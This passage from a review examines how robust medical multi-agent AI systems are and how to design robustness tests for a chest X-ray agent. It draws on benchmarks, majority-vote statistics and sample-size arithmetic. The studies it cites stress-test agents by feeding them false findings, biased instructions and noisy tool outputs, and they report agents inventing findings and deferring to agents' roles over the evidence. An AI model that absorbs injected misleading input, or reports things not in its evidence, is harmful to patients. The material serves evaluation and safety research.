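Chen and colleagues report that team discussion was the most robust overall of Meissa's three designs, "likely because multi-agent trajectories operate primarily over text". This explanation is plausible, because a sentence has no coordinates that a small error could shift and can't come back as a blank image. If they are right, a developer worried about fragile image tools could have several copies of a model discuss the case instead.

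Their evidence is eight scores on two benchmarks, MedQA's licensing exam questions and PubMedQA's questions about research abstracts. Brackets show the drop in percentage points.

| Condition | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.2 | 77.9 |
| Paraphrased outputs | 56.5 (0.7) | 76.8 (1.1) |
| Altered prompt format | 55.3 (1.9) | 75.4 (2.5) |
| No discussion | 51.8 (5.4) | 76.8 (1.1) |

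### The same changes do about the same damage

Paraphrasing and altering the prompt format are the only meaning-preserving changes that all three designs received. The average drops are very similar.

| Design | Paraphrased outputs | Altered prompt format |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, chest X-rays | 0.8 | 1.5 (one benchmark) |
| Reasoning with images | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Team discussion | 0.9 | 2.2 |

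The team has the largest drop under paraphrasing and the middle one under a new format, but these gaps are all too small to mean much. Retraining Meissa with a different random seed typically moved its team scores by 1.1 points on MedQA and 1.3 on PubMedQA. The paraphrasing drops amount to about nine of the 1,273 questions on MedQA and five or six of the 500 on PubMedQA.

The text-based team's lead must therefore come from the other changes, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the image-based designs. They shifted boxes and replaced returned images, and random images lowered those designs' scores by between 9 and 19 points.

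A text-based team is immune to bad boxes because it doesn't use them. This is a real advantage, but a single VLM that answers directly has it too, and both give up whatever the tools add. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, Meissa scored 65.2% with tool calling and 59.4% as a team. Box noise lowered the tool chain's accuracy by 2.5 points on the questions where it used tools. Even if accuracy had fallen that much across all questions, the tool chain would still have scored 62.7%, higher than the team scored without any noise.

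### Text questions were an easier test

MedQA and PubMedQA contain no images, so the comparison changes the type of question as well as the design. It could have used image questions for both designs, because Meissa's team of agents also answered questions from PathVQA and MIMIC-CXR-VQA, with every agent receiving the image at the start. However, Chen and colleagues report no robustness results for those questions.

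The type of question matters because it affects whether agents can recheck the evidence. A PubMedQA question comes with the abstract it asks about, so an agent that receives a garbled opinion from another agent can reread the abstract. When a chest X-ray classifier reports a subtle finding that a small VLM can't detect, the classifier's output may be the only usable evidence in the conversation, so corrupting it does more harm.

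On PubMedQA, too, the discussion raised the score by only 1.1 points. Paraphrasing cancelled that gain, and the altered format left the team 1.4 points below its score without discussion. A drop can look small because the discussion had added little to begin with.

Even the 1.1 figure is uncertain, because the "no discussion" row has the same scores as a different model, the version of Qwen3-VL-4B that Chen and colleagues trained only on final answers. The row may not show Meissa with its discussion switched off.

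The baselines equal the team's scores on the complete benchmarks, so either the team discussed every question or the sample includes questions that one model answered alone. Rewording the experts' opinions can't affect those solo answers. If the team discussed only 40% of the PubMedQA questions, for example, an overall drop of 1.1 points would mean a drop of about 2.8 points on those questions.

The published figures don't show that text-based teams are more stable than tool chains that work on images, but they might be. Errors could have fewer places to enter, several opinions could average out a mistake, small numerical errors could disappear when results are put into words, or the team could be relying on what it already knows instead of the image.

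### Fewer kinds of input, but more messages

A team without tools receives no coordinates or crops, so fewer kinds of input can go wrong. But it sends many more messages. Meissa's version uses three experts, two debate rounds of three turns, and a separate report before the moderator's decision. This takes about 13 messages, compared with at most four tool calls in the tool-calling design.

Some of these messages can change the whole run. If a reworded question leads the first agent to rate it "basic" instead of "intermediate", the agents don't discuss it. The moderator can also make mistakes, even when the input hasn't been altered. In one of Meissa's published runs, three experts were asked whether people in their eighties are at high risk from surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. All three correctly answered no, but the moderator answered yes, despite instructions to follow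 the majority.

The most direct evidence contradicts the claim about text-based teams. *When Teamwork Fails* stress-tested established team designs on predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using several types of patient data. The teams' weaknesses compounded, and they became disproportionately sensitive to input changes as they grew more complex. The models had no training or examples for the task, so a team trained to collaborate might do better.

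In *AgentRx*, a related benchmark, Al Jorf and Shamout (2026) had agents predict deaths and long stays in intensive care from patient summaries, vital signs, X-rays and radiology reports. Simple teams in which each agent saw one type of data were also less accurate than a single agent that read everything together, and their probabilities matched the actual outcomes less well. One likely reason is that an agent that sees only the X-ray can't check an ambiguous shadow against the patient's oxygen level. Al Jorf and Shamout didn't test reworded or corrupted inputs, but they did remove types of data to see how performance changed.

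### What a majority vote can and can't absorb

Averaging is the best argument for teams. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three agents are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the team is almost ten percentage points more accurate than any of its members. The table shows what happens when something disturbs the agents.

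| Accuracy of the three agents | Accuracy of the team | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.896 | – |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.800 | 9.6 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.784 | 11.2 |

When one agent's accuracy falls to 0.5, it is guessing. The other two are both right 64% of the time, and exactly one of them is right 32% of the time. In those split cases, the guessing agent's vote decides the answer and is right half the time, which adds 16 percentage points and brings the team's accuracy to 0.80. The team loses about a third as much accuracy as the agent that fell 30 points, but it is now no more accurate than one undisturbed agent working alone.

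When all three agents fall to 0.7, their combined loss is the same 30 points, but the team loses more. Its accuracy drops by 11.2 points, which is more than any single member's drop. Three independent voters amplify a shared loss in this way whenever their accuracy is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Voting therefore reduces the effect of damage to one member but slightly increases the effect of damage to all of them. A reworded question, a darker X-ray or a new prompt template normally affects every member.

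### Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic for Meissa's team because one model, with one vision encoder, plays all the roles. If the encoder represents a faint effusion as normal lung, the "radiologist" and the "pulmonologist" both start from that mistake. A role name changes the instructions but adds no information about the scan. Random variation in the output makes the copies differ mainly on questions where the model was already unsure, and reading one another's opinions makes them even less independent.

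Suppose the three copies are right or wrong together in 90% of cases and independent in the other 10%. The team's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.896 = 0.81, so nearly all the benefit of voting is lost.

Real teams of medical agents don't look much like independent voters. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared six team designs with single models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They used four models for text questions and four for image questions, and every team consisted of copies of one model. None of the teams used image tools.

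Averaged over all the combinations, single models scored 68.8% on text questions and 78.6% on image questions, while teams scored 68.4% and 78.2%. ReConcile, one of the team designs, ends in a vote weighted by each agent's confidence. It averaged 78.6% on image questions, the same as a single model. Three independent voters with that accuracy would have reached about 88% on yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Results for individual teams varied widely, from 14 points below their single model to 10 points above it.

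Mixing models should make errors less similar. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) built diagnostic teams from o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These teams consistently beat single-vendor teams and found correct diagnoses that every member of a single-vendor team had missed. This is evidence about accuracy, but the same reasoning suggests that wording that misleads one model may not affect the other two. However, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, found on real patient cases that combining the best individual components did not produce the best team.

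### How a misreading spreads through a discussion

Zhu and colleagues also had an AI auditor check all 14,400 team runs for ten kinds of failure. In 16.6% of runs, an agent reported something that wasn't in the question or image. The rate was 36.1% on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD. These errors usually appeared when an agent first read the case, and they often persisted into later rounds.

In one run on a pathology image, an agent initially chose the correct answer, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the picture for a view of an operation. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose B. A tester who checked only the first agent's answer would have missed the error, which was in its description of the image.

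Discussion rarely corrected such errors because the agents seldom went back to the evidence. The auditor found agents repeating their initial views at least once in 98.4% of runs, and in 86.9% of individual checks. In another run, a radiologist agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the final report followed two other agents that had called them normal.

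The teams also made errors in the synthesis step, when they combined the agents' opinions. They often accepted an answer because of the role of the agent that gave it, without checking the case. This happened in 41% to 48% of runs on the three image datasets and in under 25% on each of the text datasets. Results on text questions are therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle images, but Chen and colleagues' explanation requires generalizing from text to images.

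Doctors reviewed 200 of the failures that the auditor had flagged and confirmed 152, so the reported rates of some failures may be too high. The rate of deference to roles rose from 35% at the first synthesis to 69% at the third, but many teams stop once they agree, so the cases that reach a third round are probably the hardest. Zhu and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally and did not compare the teams with tool chains. Their results show that errors can persist and spread through prose, but not that they do so more than through boxes and crops.

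### Misleading one doctor in a simulated consultation

Two studies with overlapping research teams altered the text. Both simulated text-only consultations in which copies of GPT-4.1 played a patient, a doctor and a specialist, and another agent supplied test results.

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) located the turns where the doctor's working diagnosis changed most. At one of those turns, they added a message suggesting a category of disease. A correct suggestion raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% if it came with reasons. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 50% to 48%, a drop that looks small.

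The result was very different in 25 cases that had such turning points in both the patient interview and the specialist consultation. A wrong suggestion during the patient interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%, or seven fewer correct diagnoses. The doctor could still consult the specialist for up to five turns afterwards, but this evidently didn't restore accuracy. A wrong suggestion during the specialist consultation lowered accuracy to 40%. The abstract's figure of up to a 6% loss excludes these cases. With so few cases the size of the effect is uncertain, but a 28-point drop in a system that works entirely in text is hard to reconcile with the idea that text is protective in itself.

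In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues instead gave the doctor agent a biased instruction. To imitate recency bias, for example, they told it about a similar patient who turned out to have cancer. They tried 33 biases on 25 cases from each of two datasets, and accuracy fell in every condition. The largest drop, from 80% to 48% on MedQA, came from encouraging the doctor to settle on a diagnosis too early. Telling it to go along with popular opinion lowered accuracy on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from 52% to 24%.

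These drops may be overstated because all 33 conditions share one baseline per dataset. If Hassan and colleagues' baseline run was unusually good, every bias would look more harmful than it was. On MedQA, the baseline is 20 correct answers out of 25 (80%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. Liu and colleagues measured 58% when they ran a similar simulation on all 214 cases in the dataset.

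Both studies changed the meaning of the input, because a wrong suggestion adds false evidence and a biased instruction directs the agent to reason badly. Neither study included a single agent or an image-based tool chain as a control. The results are evidence against the idea that a second agent reliably catches the first one's mistake, but they can't show which design is most stable.

### Prose removes small errors and hides large ones

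Turning a measurement into a sentence works like rounding. If a grounding tool's box is 0.02 too far to the right, an agent that sees it will probably still write "fluid at the right lung base", so the error doesn't reach the other agents. This helps with questions about which lung is affected or whether a finding is present.

Rounding also turns some small measurement errors into wrong findings. A common rule of thumb is that a heart is enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. Suppose the true ratio of heart width to chest width is 0.49 and the tool measures 0.51. A tool chain that passes on 0.51 lets a later step treat the result as borderline. If an agent in a text-based team writes only "the heart is enlarged", the agents that read this can't tell 0.51 from 0.65. They may also rely on it more, since a finding in prose can influence agents more than the same kind of finding in a tool's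 structured output.

Meissa's results can't show whether this kind of smoothing occurred, because the team's inputs included no measurements to shift. The label "text-based" also partly fits the tool-calling design, whose tools send the agent scores, reports and even box coordinates as text. If text alone made a system stable, tool calling should have been nearly as robust as the team to every change, including box noise.

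### A team can be steady because it isn't looking

A model can give the same answer to a reworded question because it ignores the image. In a team, this can also happen when the first member describes the scan and the others respond to the description instead of the image. In 4.6% of runs in Zhu and colleagues' audit, and 16.3% of those on PathVQA, agents answered without using the image or other input that the question required. One question was about a boxed structure with arrows in a picture of amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit. The agent replied with a general statement about amyloid fibrils and never examined the structure.

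If a tester swapped in another patient's scan after the first description, such a team might not change its answer at all. Meissa's team could not make this mistake on MedQA and PubMedQA, which contain no images, so its small drops there don't show whether stability on images would come from robustness or from failing to notice that the scan had changed.

### Where dividing the work does help

Some evidence favours teams, mostly those that divide the work rather than debate it. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave language models batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks, such as finding information in records and calculating doses. Accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80 when one agent handled the whole batch, but only from 90.6% to 65.3% when a coordinator gave each task to a separate agent.

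That is a large gain in stability, but it probably came from giving each worker less to read. The workers didn't vote or correct one another. Shorter inputs might also help a tool chain, since Meissa's accuracy fell when its conversations grew long. A separate agent could read each X-ray tool's output and pass on a short result.

*Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) claims more directly that using a team of agents to predict deaths from hospital records makes the system more robust to retrieved material, such as medical references and records of similar patients. With large models and both kinds of material, the team's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 54.4, compared with 52.8 for a single agent. Removing the medical references lowered the team's score to 51.3. The smaller single agent did much worse and predicted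 death for most patients, so a team may matter more when the model is weak. However, adding or removing useful references doesn't test how the system handles corrupted ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude in their review that multi-agent designs are "not inherently more reliable" than single agents, which fits these mixed results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* likewise says that the gains from general-purpose teams on popular benchmarks are often minimal.

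### An experiment that could settle it

A fair comparison would give both designs the same model, image questions and input changes. Meissa is a convenient candidate because it has already answered the 1,000 MIMIC-CXR-VQA test questions both as a tool-calling agent and as a team. But the claim combines the effect of having a team with the effect of using text, so separating them would take four versions, with a team and a tool chain each tested once on text and once on images.

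| | Findings arrive as boxes, crops and scores | Findings arrive as sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A | B |
| Team of three | C | D |

All four versions would use the same X-ray tools. For B and D, a simple program would turn each tool's output into a fixed sentence, so that a box over the lower right lung becomes "the finding is at the right lung base". The tester would shift the box before this conversion, so that the error could disappear just as it could in a real team. The tester would also give every version the same reworded questions, altered prompt formats, degraded X-rays and false findings.

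If Chen and colleagues are right, D will be more stable than A. If B is as stable as D, the stability comes from the sentences and the team is unnecessary. If C is as stable as D, the stability comes from the team and the images are not the problem. To rule out extra computation as the reason for the team's advantage, the single agent should answer each question several times and take a majority vote, using about as many model calls in total as the team.

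The tester should also disturb one team member in some runs and all of them in others. Each of the four explanations then predicts a different result. As a precedent in general-purpose teams, *MA-Mesh* (2026) separately simulates agents that stop working, errors in agents' prompts, and messages partly corrupted in transit.

| Explanation | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Fewer places for an error to enter | The team loses its advantage when the same number of messages contain an error in both designs |
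| Averaging over opinions | The team withstands a change to one member's input, but not a change to the question or X-ray that all members share |
| Prose smooths over small errors | A single agent also becomes more stable when boxes become sentences, but only for small shifts |
| Reliance on prior knowledge | The team keeps its answers even when the tester swaps in another patient's X-ray |

The last result would count against the team, however stable its answers looked on the other tests.

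## How should such a robustness test be designed?

Suppose a hospital wants to test a chest X-ray agent like MedRAX, which calls a classifier, a grounding tool and a report generator before it answers. The testers have 300 X-rays, each from a different patient. Each X-ray comes with a yes-or-no question about a finding in a particular place, such as "Is there an effusion on the right?" The correct answer is yes for 120 of the questions.

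### Decide what the right response is

Before running the test, the testers should write down for each case whether the agent should keep its answer, change it or decline to answer. Clinicians should then check that these expected responses are correct.

| Change | Right response | What clinicians confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question or tool report | Same answer | The new wording has the same meaning, side and degree of certainty |
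| Slightly shifted box | Same answer | The box still marks the same finding |
| Mild noise or low contrast | Same answer | They can still answer from the altered X-ray |
| Blank or unreadable X-ray | No answer, and a request for a new image | They can't answer either |
| Another patient's X-ray | The answer for the new X-ray | The new X-ray's label is correct |
| Classifier score for an effusion cut from 95% to 5% | Same answer | The effusion is visible without the classifier |

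*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) used this approach on the text records of 224 cancer patients. Each of the 12 kinds of edit had a rule, written in advance, for how the treatment advice should change. For example, if an edit changed a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending trastuzumab and other drugs that target the HER2 protein. An AI judge gave 1 point for a correct update, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.

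Six general-purpose models averaged between 0.31 and 0.47. Grok 4.20 ranked first on responding to edits, although its advice on the unedited records overlapped least with expert oncologists' recommendations. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth on overlap and last on responding to edits. Six models are too few to show that the two rankings are generally opposed, but a good match with expert advice doesn't guarantee that a model will update its advice when the facts change.

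All six models scored 0.17 or lower on edits to a patient's surgical history. Turk calls this a universal safety blind spot, but many of the edits were faulty. Three medical professionals reviewed a sample of 100 scored outputs and flagged 37 as based on medically incoherent records, including 29 of the 49 with surgery edits. Some edits added a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Turk also warns that an edit could delete an operation while later notes still called the patient "post-op". A model that sensibly ignored such an edit scored zero. Turk reports that the weakness remains in the coherent cases, but there were only 20, spread over six models.

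Turk wrote the edits and scoring rules without independent clinical review, so the problems came to light only after the models had run. It is better to review the tasks first, as Ashraf and colleagues did for MedCTA, the set of 107 clinical tasks for tool-using agents. They asked clinicians, who didn't see any model's answers, to check that each image was readable, the question realistic, the reference steps plausible and the answer correct. Several clinicians judged a sample independently, and the researchers measured their agreement before settling any differences.

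This review took 85 hours, or about 48 minutes per task. At that rate, 300 cases would take nearly 240 hours, though yes-or-no questions with existing radiologist labels should go faster. The testers could have two radiologists review every altered image and false finding, but only a random sample of the rewordings. To check a rewording, the radiologists can apply the rule that Sadanandan and Behzadan gave their AI judge, that the original and reworded questions must have the same answer for every possible X-ray.

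The agent also needs a way to decline to answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meissa has no mechanism for this, and a prompt that accepts only "yes" or "no" would prevent any agent from declining. The instructions should allow "cannot tell" in every condition, including the unchanged one, so that only the input being tested differs between conditions.

### Change one thing at a time

If the testers reword the question and darken the X-ray in the same run, they can't tell which change caused a new error. Each run should therefore change only one entry point, as Xu and colleagues do in their benchmark for office agents. Testing each change at three strengths is enough to show whether the damage grows gradually or starts suddenly.

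The noise added to a bounding box should scale with the size of the box, because a ten-pixel shift can cut out most of a nodule but almost none of a lung. To choose the amount of noise, three radiologists could draw boxes around the same 50 findings. If their edges typically differ by 8% of the box's width, a mild shift would be about 2 pixels for a 30-pixel nodule and 32 pixels for a 400-pixel lung. A strong shift could match the radiologists' largest disagreements. Nodules and hazy opacities need separate estimates.

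The timing of the noise also matters. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to users' messages and tool outputs while 24 general-purpose models worked on everyday tasks. For most of the models they examined, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the start or end. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left near the end. A test of the X-ray agent should therefore treat a false classifier score before the grounding call and the same score just before the answer as separate conditions.

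Wang and colleagues used one noise generator, with fixed instructions, for every model. This is fairer than making new noise for each model. The X-ray testers can go further by saving the altered inputs and giving every agent the same ones. But the researchers had tuned the generator's instructions to lower the performance of one strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The average fall in accuracy, 20.8%, is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a user would normally see. A hospital needs results from at least one set of changes that occur at realistic rates, with results for deliberately difficult changes reported separately.

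It's also unclear how many tasks could still be solved after the noise was added. The researchers argue that faulty tool outputs did more harm than unclear requests because such outputs cause a complete loss of evidence. If so, some tasks no longer had an answer the agent could find. This is another reason to have people check the altered cases instead of relying on an automatic rule.

After testing each change alone, the testers can try a few pairs that are likely to occur together, such as a poor scan and a misplaced box. As with Zheng and colleagues' combined changes, the baseline is the result expected if the two effects are unrelated. If 90% of the agent's correct answers stay correct with the poor scan and 80% stay correct with the misplaced box, the baseline for both together is about 72%.

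Computing time is unlikely to limit the test. Nine changes at three strengths, plus a few unchanged runs and controls, require roughly 35 runs per case, or 10,500 in total. Meissa takes 10.6 seconds to answer a question with tools, so at that speed all the runs would take about 31 hours on one graphics processor.

### Fix the cases and confirm that each change arrived

The testers should choose the 300 cases before the first altered run and keep all of them in the main analysis. Meissa's developers kept only the cases where the agent calls a tool, but changing the input may affect whether the agent calls one, and therefore which cases are kept.

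Suppose the agent normally uses tools on 80 cases and gets 52 right, or 65%. Under a new prompt format, it also uses tools on 20 easy cases and gets 18 right, the same 18 it got right without tools. Its accuracy on cases with tool use rises to 70%, even though none of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues report that Meissa used tools for 4% of easy questions, 38% of medium ones and 97% of hard ones, so even a small shift in when it uses tools would change the mix of difficulty among the tool-using cases. To prevent this, the test should fix the list of tool-using cases from a separate run with unchanged inputs, and analyse those cases alongside the full 300.

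Comparing different sets of questions can also produce odd results. When Chen and colleagues added noise to a CT agent's measurements, its accuracy on medical judgements was lower with 10% noise (45.5%) than with 25% (48.2%) or 50% (47.6%). More noise shouldn't improve accuracy, so the most likely explanation is sampling error, as the noisy runs covered only a fraction of the questions.

Testers also need to record whether each change reached the agent. In Roy and colleagues' test with false findings, one model's error rate was 37.5% in the cases where it saw the finding but 20.0% across all cases. The first number measures how the agent handles a false finding that it sees. The second measures how often a false finding would harm its answers in use, which also depends on how often it sees one. But the agent again selected the cases in which it saw the finding, so testers shouldn't use the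 first number to rank models.

A replay avoids this problem. The testers save the unchanged run, restart it from just after a tool call, and replace that tool's output. Every case then receives the change, and everything before the change is identical. The agent can still make further calls, which go to the real tools.

The log should contain the exact text and images that the agent received, because software can undo a change before it reaches the agent. If a grounding tool rounds its coordinates to one decimal place, a shift from 0.50 to 0.52 disappears. Similarly, 73 of 862 edits in Turk changed nothing because there was no matching text to alter, and Turk dropped those cases. That was reasonable because the failure depended on the record and not on the model. Dropping cases because the agent didn't open a report would bias the result.

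An agent can also receive a change and not act on it. Turk repeated 100 of the surgery edits with agents that opened the record one section at a time. Five of the six models scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher than when they had the whole record in the prompt. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05, although it opened largely the same sections as the others. Without the log of opened sections, a reader might have concluded that it had missed the relevant section.

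### Measure how much the answers vary anyway

Running the agent several times on the unchanged inputs shows how often its answers vary by chance. If two of these runs disagree on 18 of the 300 cases (6%) and a rewording changes 32 answers (10.7%), the rewording accounts for only about 4.7 of those 10.7 percentage points.

The accuracy drop needs less correction for random variation, which turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The count of commission errors does need correcting. If the testers select the cases that the agent got right the first time, some of those answers were lucky, and the agent would get them wrong on a second run even without a false report. Running the same cases again with a true report, or with no new report, shows how many answers change for this reason.

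Wang and colleagues ran every task four times in each condition. The standard deviation of a model's success rate across runs was usually between 1 and 4 points, as large as many of the drops that other papers attribute to rewording. Repeating the test three or four times with unchanged inputs is practical for an X-ray agent, and it also shows how much the agent's results vary from run to run, which the hospital should want to know anyway.

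### Include runs with no image, another image and no tools

An agent that ignores the X-ray will pass every test in which its answer should stay the same. Testers can detect this by replacing the X-ray with a blank image and checking whether the agent still answers confidently. The agent's tools may read the image from a separate file, so testers have to blank that file too. Otherwise, a classifier that detects an effusion in the original image will still report it, and the agent will have good reason to say the patient has one.

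For the other control, the testers replace the X-ray with another patient's and score the agent against the new label. They should pick replacements with the opposite answer. If 120 of 300 cases are positive, a random replacement would have the same correct answer about 52% of the time, so an agent that kept its old answer could still be scored as correct. The tools must again receive the replacement X-ray too, unless the testers want to see what happens when the tools and the agent are given different patients' X-rays.

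Running the agent without tools shows how far its score could fall when they fail. On MedCTA, GPT-5.4 scored 31.5% when it chose its own tools, 49.5% when the researchers told it which tool to use next, and 60.7% as a VLM without tools. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 which tool to use raised its score from 31.3% to 66.4%. If GPT-5.4's score had held steady after a tester broke its tools, that would have been weak evidence of robustness, because the working tools were already making its answers worse.

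Such low scores also limit what a robustness test can find. An agent that gets 31.5% of 107 tasks right has only about 34 correct answers that a change to the input could make wrong. The test is more informative if the agent scores reasonably well on the unchanged cases.

### Is a drop of 2.7 points real?

Suppose the agent answers all 300 questions in their original wording and then in a new one. Twenty answers go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by only 8 answers, or 2.7 percentage points, but 32 answers, or 10.7%, change between right and wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, 10.7% is also the flip rate.

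McNemar's test is the standard one for paired results like these. It ignores the 268 cases where correctness stayed the same, since they don't favour either wording. If the rewording had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the other 32 cases would be equally likely to have moved in either direction. The chance of 20 or more moving in the observed direction would then be 0.108. The exact test also counts results this lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the figure to p = 0.22. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in five tries.

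A 95% confidence interval for the drop is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where b = 20, c = 12 and n = 300. This gives 2.7 ± 3.7 points, so the data fit anything from a gain of 1 point to a loss of about 6. The hospital can't conclude that rewording harms the agent, but it can't conclude that rewording is harmless either.

Pairing the two runs reduces the margin of error to 3.7 points. If the testers had treated the runs as separate groups of patients, with accuracies of 75.0% and 72.3%, the margin would have been about 7 points. When a paper publishes only the two accuracies, readers have to use the wider interval because they can't calculate b and c from the totals. Roy and colleagues report both counts for every comparison, so readers can see how few cases some of the results depend on.

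### How many cases would a 2-point drop need?

Let q be the share of cases that change in correctness and d the drop the testers want to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the number of cases is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × q/d².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from those two choices. With q = 0.107 and d = 0.02, the test needs about 2,100 cases, seven times as many as the hospital has.

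| Share of cases that change | Cases needed for a 2-point drop | Cases needed for a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 160 |
| 10.7% | 2,100 | 330 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 |

With 300 cases and the same share of changes, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 5 points or more. With MedCTA's 107 tasks, the limit would be about 9 points. These figures assume that each case comes from a different patient. Ten questions about one X-ray provide less information than one question about each of ten X-rays, so a benchmark that reuses images needs more questions, and its confidence intervals should come from resampling patients.

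Showing that the agent is robust takes just as many cases. The confidence interval for the drop must lie entirely below an acceptable loss, such as 2 points. If the true drop is zero and 10.7% of cases change, a test needs about 2,100 cases to have an 80% chance of producing such an interval. A small study that finds no significant drop falls far short of showing robustness.

Reducing q is easier than finding more patients. If many of the 32 changes are ordinary variation between runs, the testers can run each case several times in each condition and compare the averages. Each case then has an average score instead of being right or wrong, so they need a different statistical test, such as one that resamples patients. Repeated runs can't fully replace new patients, because the agent may be sensitive on some kinds of X-ray that the 300 don't include.

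Testing many changes also makes false positives more likely. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, there's a 46% chance at least one will fall below p = 0.05. Roy and colleagues and Hanna and Feng both use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Testers can preserve more sensitivity by naming two or three main comparisons beforehand and calling the rest exploratory. They should deposit the plan in a repository that publicly records the date. Roy and colleagues wrote their plan in advance but kept it locally, so they describe their study as "pre-specified" rather than "pre-registered".

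### What should the testers report?

The overall drop can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the 32 changed answers divide like this between X-rays with and without the finding in question:

| | Finding present (120) | Finding absent (180) | All (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong to right | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Accuracy drop in points | 10.0 | −2.2 | 2.7 |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.008 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

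With the new wording, the agent answers "no" more often, so it misses 12 more findings and raises four fewer false alarms. A patient with an undetected pneumothorax is usually in more danger than one who gets an unnecessary second look, so the test should report the drop in performance separately for each kind of error, with its own confidence interval. Testers must plan this split in advance, because if they search through enough subgroups, they will find one with a small p-value.

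Testers should report the flip rate alongside the drop in accuracy, and include the flip rate from rerunning the agent on unchanged inputs. For rewordings, they should also report the share of cases that the agent gets right under every wording. If an agent scores 80% on each of five wordings, that share could be 80%, if it fails the same cases each time, or zero, if it fails a different fifth of the cases under each wording. The share can only fall or stay the same as wordings are added, so testers should also report how many they used.

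For false reports, the main figure is the commission error rate, with separate rates for reports that deny a real finding and reports that invent one. The rate from true reports should appear beside these as a baseline.

Testers should report failures to finish separately. In MedCTA, 64.2% of runs had a technical error, such as a badly formed tool call, and nearly all used fewer tools than the reference solution. If a blank crop makes the agent repeat its calls until it reaches the limit, and the testers drop those cases, the results won't show the harm. Hanna and Feng avoid this by reporting accuracy both with unusable replies counted as wrong and with them left out.

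The protocol should distinguish refusals from crashes. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies because they couldn't read them as yes or no. These included replies such as "cannot determine", which may be the best answer for a blurred X-ray. The protocol should count a refusal as correct if the clinicians couldn't answer either, and as a lost answer if they could.

Some testers also want to know whether the agent reached its answer properly. AgentNoiseBench has a measure that counts a run as successful only if every step was valid. Such a strict measure can make a robustness test useless when agents are weak. All 18 models scored zero on MedCTA's strictest measure of whole runs, so no change to the input could have lowered their scores. Reporting the quality of the steps separately and publishing the full logs is more informative.

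### How do existing tests compare?

| Test | Material | Changes | Clinical review | Runs per case and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Meissa) | Medical images and text | Six, each at one strength | None reported | One for each of three trained versions |
| Roy and colleagues | 20 radiology questions | False findings | None | One |
| Ashraf and colleagues (MedCTA) | 107 clinical tasks, mostly with images | None | All tasks, before testing | One |
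| Wang and colleagues (AgentNoiseBench) | Everyday tasks in text | Ten kinds of user and tool noise | Not applicable | Four |
| Turk | 224 cancer records in text | 12 edits to patient facts | 100 outputs, after testing | One |

None of these tests could be applied to the hospital's agent without changes. Meissa's test is the only one with shifted boxes and replaced images, but its reported results don't separate new errors from corrections. MedCTA has the best clinical checking and would be a natural base for a robustness test, but its 107 tasks are enough to detect only large drops in performance. Its five tools also don't include segmentation, so a tester would have to add tasks that depend on masks.

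Turk's design is the most useful complement to tests of rewording, since an agent scores well for changing its answer when it should. A version for X-rays could replace an image with an earlier or later one from the same patient, such as one taken after an effusion has cleared. The rest of the record would stay plausible, which would avoid most of the incoherence that Turk's text edits created. The clinicians would still need to remove any later notes that mention the old effusion.

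### What do regulators ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". It recommends this "as appropriate", depending on the risk. The passage doesn't list changes to test or set an acceptable drop in performance, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify both.

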